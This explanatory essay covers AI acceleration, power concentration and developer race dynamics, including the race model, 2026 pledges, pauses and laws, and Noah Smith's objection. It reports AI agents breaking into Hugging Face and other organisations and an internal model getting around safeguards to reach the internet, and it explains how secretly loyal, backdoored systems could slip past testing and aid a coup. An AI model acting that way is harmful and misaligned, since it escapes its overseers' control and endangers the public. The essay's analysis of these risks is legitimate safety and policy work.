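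Secrecy also deprives the leader of sales revenue that could pay for chips. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could live on investors' money for about five years, as DeepMind had lived on its parent company's. That is plausible for a project with a wealthy parent company or for a government programme, but harder for a company that has to keep raising enormous sums, because its investors will want to see products.

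### Taking power with few helpers

In a comment on her own reading guide, KatjaGrace points out that the United States might have dominated the world with its nuclear monopoly, but it would have been hard for any small group within the atomic bomb project to do so. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists answered to the army, the army to the president and the president to the voters. A plan to seize power would have needed the cooperation of many people who could have refused.

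*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. Those who might attempt a coup include heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. The paper describes three ways AI could help them.

One danger is open replacement, in which a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. This danger depends on how much of the state has been automated, and it could develop over twenty years of slow progress. Acceleration makes it worse mainly because leaders could automate the army before a legislature decides whose orders the machines must refuse.

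The head of an AI project could also train systems that appear to serve their customers but are secretly loyal to him. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them. Testing is unlikely to reveal the hidden behaviour if it is rare enough. If one situation in a million triggers it, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A disloyal system used to automate AI research could also pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.

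Exclusive access is the danger that depends most on acceleration. A few senior people in a company or government could have sole use of systems that are superhuman at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use these systems to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. This would work only while nobody else had comparable systems. If progress were steady, a four-month lead would leave their opponents with software about half as efficient, but if progress accelerated, the gap near the end of the acceleration might be large enough for a few people to outplan everyone else.

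Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They ask governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy the AI in critical systems from more than one supplier. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuses.

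Using several suppliers protects an army only if their products are of similar quality. If one company's system is far better, generals will be reluctant to give half the work to an inferior one, and the inferior system may be unable to detect what the better one is doing. The safeguard is therefore strongest while developers have similar capabilities, which is a reason to adopt it early. Sharing powerful systems carries a different risk, because each additional user could misuse or steal them. Limited sharing with courts, legislators and outside auditors would preserve much of the check on a small group without giving everyone a tool for designing weapons.

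### Where the influence goes

Acceleration concentrates influence if the leader makes most of the relevant discoveries itself, keeps them secret, and can act on them before its rivals make the same discoveries. A large advantage in chips makes this more likely because it lets the leader's head start grow. Influence spreads if most progress comes from published research or released models that others can copy, if software soon reaches a limit, or if exploiting better software takes years of construction that others can see.

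The public evidence from 2026 fits the second description better. Four months is a short delay, and no company has kept first place for long, so a decisive advantage for one company seems unlikely at the current pace. But much of this evidence depends on developers continuing to release their best models, and a fast feedback loop would give them more reason to hold those models back. A company that did most of its research with unreleased AI could become much harder to catch without any change in the public rankings.

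Influence can also be spread among a few leading developers but not beyond them. If five companies stay within four months of one another while governments, universities and smaller firms fall two years behind, no single company can dominate the other four, but the five together would still hold nearly all the capability. Outsiders would have to rely on competition among the five, or on the state's power over them, to limit how they use it.

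## What a single developer can change

If one developer slows down to work more safely, a rival may take its place. Suppose five companies are a few months apart and one delays a dangerous model. The other four still build similar ones, perhaps with less care, and the company that held back loses customers, researchers and some of its influence over what happens next. Any one company's conduct could then matter very little, even if the conduct of all five together mattered enormously.

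This objection is more convincing about restraint than about recklessness, because a careful rival can't undo a careless company's accident. If each of the five companies independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. That total falls to 7.8 per cent if one company eliminates its own risk, but rises to 17 per cent if one company lets its risk reach 10 per cent.

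### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about rivals into a mathematical model, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score wins, where

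score = capability − safety.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, and a disaster at 0. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

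Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses

safety = μ / (en),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. In a crowded race those cases are rare, so each team has less to lose by cutting corners.

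The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 1.5. This value of μ means that skill and luck together can be worth up to 1.5 times as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

More knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.2 points ahead when enmity is 1 chooses a safety level of 20 per cent and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because a rival close behind could overtake it if it were more careful.

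One exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters far more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Another exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

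Reducing enmity always helps. In the top row of the table, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 25 per cent to zero with two teams and from 70 to 40 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Faster research could make corner-cutting more tempting. In the earlier example, AI cut a 100-day project to 19 days, ten of which were still human work. If those ten days are safety checks, skipping them saves a tenth of the time on the original project but more than half on the faster one. In the model, skipping them lowers μ, which always raises the risk.

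### A careful team and its rivals

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that takes every precaution whatever its rivals do, but its effect can be calculated from their assumptions. With two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, the risk of disaster falls from 25 to 16 per cent if one team decides to be completely safe and the other changes nothing. If the other team knows about the decision, its best response is to raise its own safety from 75 to 90 per cent, because it is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster. The risk then falls to 5 per cent.

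With five teams, the same decision lowers the risk only from 70 to 69 per cent if the others ignore it, because the careful team almost never wins. If all four rivals respond, the risk falls to 62 per cent.

One developer's restraint can change a lot in a race between two companies but rather little in a race among five. Most of the benefit comes from the rivals' response, and they will respond only if they believe the company really is being careful. A pledge that outsiders can verify should therefore do more good than one they have to take on trust.

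The model has a single race with one winner, and teams don't learn from accidents along the way. Real developers release one AI system after another, and several can succeed at once. Safety is also only a handicap in the model, whereas some customers will pay more for a system that does what they ask. These differences give a careful company more influence than it has in the model, but they don't remove the pressure to cut corners.

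### Ways to influence rivals

Amodei's argument for Anthropic's existence depends on the company changing what its rivals do, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Recruitment also puts pressure on rivals. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

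A published safety method is probably the best answer to the replacement objection, because it can make rivals safer even if its inventor falls behind. It can do this by reducing how much a precaution slows a company down. In the race model, however, telling rivals how far ahead or behind they are is usually dangerous, though telling an auditor need not be. Anthropic similarly said it removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed because the details might have helped other developers go faster.

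Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the gains in safety do not justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also suspects that some recruits mention a responsible practice mainly to show that they will fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to candidates.

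The dispute depends on how much safer Anthropic has made its rivals and how much it has sped them up. Nobody has measured either effect, but the events of 2026 give some evidence about the effect on safety.

### Pledges and pauses

In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, had committed it to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the reasoning of the replacement objection.

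The change didn't slow Anthropic down, and it removed a promise that rivals might have felt pressure to match. Anyone can read the new policy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the condition for pausing is met, because the size of a lead depends partly on unreleased models.

Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work that summer, after their agents had reached outside systems. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

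OpenAI stopped again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the timing to its own judgement.

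The companies lost weeks of training to these pauses, and OpenAI also lost a product launch. The pauses are poor evidence that one company's restraint leads others to follow, because each company was responding mainly to its own incidents. Outsiders could examine what had gone wrong at Hugging Face through reports by METR and Redwood Research, but they had to rely largely on the companies' own statements about how long and how broad the pauses were.

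### The September call and the accord

On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

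Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two need partners. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and require government support. Competition law, for instance, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, though such an agreement would be the most direct answer to the replacement objection.

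ETV Bharat reports that Sam Altman supported giving evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI made the same commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to a delay of Meta's own model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

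This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival matching a company's voluntary step. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. But Zvi thinks neither company has fully kept the promise. Both are letting evaluators in, he writes, but without an employee's full access, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator who can't see how the newest models work may still catch a broken commitment, but will find it harder to judge whether the training is safe.

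A letter from employees in the AI industry also uses the phrase "pacing the frontier." *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) argues that most of the letter's signatories want AI to advance at least as fast today as the letter's opponents want it to, but that they also want to prevent a sudden and extreme acceleration. Daniel Eth, whose work on software feedback loops appears earlier, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

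The letter binds no company, so it contains no commitment that an outsider could verify. Its signatories may risk their standing with employers, but the employers give up nothing unless they act on it. Employees have some influence because skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, and Amodei's account of recruitment relies on this. Automation would weaken that influence because companies would need fewer researchers.

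On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. Since the main competitors signed together, no company had to fear that its promise would put it at a disadvantage. But the accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. A company can save money by doing less than it promised, and outsiders will find out only if the auditors have enough access and can publish what they see.

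### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's most expensive voluntary step was to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

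Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to safety and security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens had already moved, that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, and that it will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Anthropic announced all this 11 days after its initial public offering, which raised $81.3 billion.

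*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up about a third of its lead. The real loss is probably less, because smaller-scale research continues. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for part of the delay.

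Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Even if a new model doubles the pace of research, Anthropic loses only two weeks' work under its own rule. Anthropic presents its measures as experiments that it has not promised to keep, so a rival can't count on them.

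Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This suggests that the two companies were moving in the same direction. But a company gives up much less by proposing future limits than by delaying a training run, and OpenAI's own delay had come in September, before Anthropic's.

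Outsiders can eventually check part of the November announcement. If a much stronger model appears too early in 2027, they will have reason to doubt the delay. They can't directly observe whether Anthropic has kept to its two-week rule, because the whole process is internal, but embedded evaluators could check this if they have access to the records.

Over the year, companies followed one another most readily when a step required little sacrifice, as endorsing evaluators and signing the accord did at first, or when all of them took it together. Pauses that required significant sacrifice mostly followed a company's own incidents. By early December, it was too soon to tell whether rivals would match Anthropic's November delay. This pattern is roughly what one would expect in a race with several competitors, though one year with few cases can't establish it.

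### Who can act on every developer at once

Governments can avoid the replacement problem within their borders because they can bind every developer there. A state can require a licence to train a large model, send auditors into companies, and fine or imprison anyone who lies to them. In an emergency it can also take over a project or build its own, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A takeover solves the problem of commercial rivals but gives the power to one government, which courts and legislatures may find harder to restrain than a company.

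Amodei's legislative proposals would use much of this power. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes his five principles. Companies would assess risks before training, internal use and release. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test the models and could block unacceptable ones. All leading developers would accept embedded evaluators and observe the waiting period. Regulators could stop a company from training models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be, so it is hard to judge how much the last principle would slow developers down.

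He wants compulsory rules because, according to Diario TI, a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. This is a large concession about what Anthropic can achieve by example, since a company could persuade four of its five rivals and still leave the public exposed to the fifth.

Zvi supports compulsory risk reports and testing but doubts that they will have "teeth". A company could write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, a company can't drop even a weak legal requirement when competition makes it inconvenient, the way Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge in February.

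A government has no direct authority over developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long American halt could let Chinese developers take the lead. He argues for keeping chip export controls and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which could prevent misunderstandings but does not limit either country's progress.

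Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises advice to the American government from RAND, a research organisation. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND recommends investing now in ways to keep options open. These include monitoring computing hardware, building technology to verify agreements, and training officials to understand what they regulate. Without these, a government may have the legal authority to stop a dangerous project but no way to find it.

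Owners of chips and data centres can also stop a developer quickly. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so a company that rents them depends on their owner throughout. Advanced chips also have fewer suppliers than buyers, which makes a supplier harder to replace than a customer. But suppliers earn more when developers expand, and some build competing models. Their power is therefore most useful to public safety when a government directs it, for example by requiring data centres to report very large runs.

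Investors have the most influence while a company still needs their money. After Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion, a shareholder who disliked its safety policy could sell the shares, but another investor would buy them and the company would keep the money it had raised. Large shareholders can vote against directors or demand better reporting. They may just as easily demand faster development, since they bear only a small part of the harm if an accident hurts other people.

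Customers can switch to another developer, which gives developers a reason to make their products reliable. A large buyer such as a government can require an outside audit before it signs a contract. But if developers keep their strongest systems for internal research, buyers can't compare the safety of those systems or refuse to use them.

### The laws in force

California, New York and the European Union have binding rules for the most capable models. The two state laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare. Some start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them the cost of compliance.

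| Law | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate and reduce the risks of the most capable models, and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
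| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Review the safety framework every year, report critical incidents within 72 hours (24 in some cases) |

In Europe, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California and New York rely much more on what developers tell them. Kwon and Casper found no provision in either state's law for independently verifying those reports, so a company that misjudged its own risks might pass the error on to the regulator.

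Internal use remains the biggest gap. Both state laws require companies to summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use, but these summaries don't necessarily show how quickly AI is taking over their research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI's use in AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A regulator might therefore learn that a model had broken into another company's computers but not that it had doubled the pace of its developer's research.

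To close this gap, Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the division of research spending. They also want companies to report who decides to expand a system's internal use, where the system influences important research decisions, and how people oversee it. Such reports could go to governments and auditors but not to rivals, which avoids the danger that public information creates in the race model.

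Legislatures have been much slower than developers. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. He described the transparency laws that Anthropic and others had supported as insufficient, though they had seemed the most that was possible at the time. By the end of November, he wanted any federal law to set a minimum and leave the states free to go further. His principles were still proposals, and Anthropic's version of them applied only to Anthropic.

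### Noah Smith's objection

The economist Noah Smith thinks much of this debate is beside the point. In a 20 November post on Noahpinion, he argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can do little about how it turns out. Halving the pace of progress would delay the moment when AI is capable enough to start one, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, but wouldn't prevent it. Only a complete halt would, and Smith doesn't believe one is achievable.

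Smith quotes Vinge's 1993 warning that the competitive advantages of automation are so great that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. This is the replacement objection applied to the whole world. Smith is slightly more hopeful, because he thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough.

Smith is right that no single company can prevent an explosion by pausing. Anthropic's six weeks can delay the first one by at most six weeks, and by less if a rival gets there first. But a delay can also give researchers time to finish safeguards. Suppose adequate safeguards need three more years of work from late 2026. If the critical level of ability is two years away, the safeguards come a year too late. Halving the pace of AI progress gives researchers four years, so the safeguards are ready in time. Slowing down would not change the outcome if the safeguards needed only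 one year, because they would be ready at either pace, or if they needed ten, because they would be late at both. Two extra years can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on how hard the problem is.

This assumes that slowing AI progress slows safety research less. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers today's models far more informative and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But if useful safety research always requires the newest model, slowing the models also slows the research, and Smith's view becomes more plausible.

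Smith anticipates part of this reply. He says that in a sudden explosion, human safety research will immediately fall behind, and superintelligent AI will decide on its own alignment. But that makes the last systems that people train especially important, because those systems would begin the work on their successors. Careful training beforehand could affect everything that follows if these systems reliably try to preserve the goals their developers gave them, but it may affect very little if goals drift unpredictably from one generation to the next. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the evidence doesn't justify Smith's confidence that people can't influence the outcome.

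Governments and developers could also slow the explosion itself. Smith mostly discusses how long it takes to reach the critical level, but a waiting period between generations would still apply afterwards. If each new model could not work on its successor for 90 days, outsiders would have that time to examine it, however capable it was. The rule would have to bind every developer close to the lead, and it would fail if people lost control of the systems it covered.

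Other important decisions don't depend on solving alignment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several "forks in the road", including who controls superintelligence, how people deal with new weapons, what rights digital beings have, and who gets newly valuable resources in space. A company can decide in advance that no executive may use its strongest model alone, and a legislature can decide whose orders military AI must refuse. These choices could matter even if nobody could postpone an intelligence explosion. They also have to be made early. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) quotes Chan and colleagues' warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

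Smith's other argument is that steady progress might be just as dangerous. Within a few years, he writes, AI went from struggling with simple sums to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. At the present rate it will surpass people in most fields fairly soon anyway. This is a good reason not to base every precaution on forecasts of an explosion. It also makes developers' conduct matter more under steady progress, which gives rivals, regulators and customers more time than an explosion would to respond to what a careful developer does.
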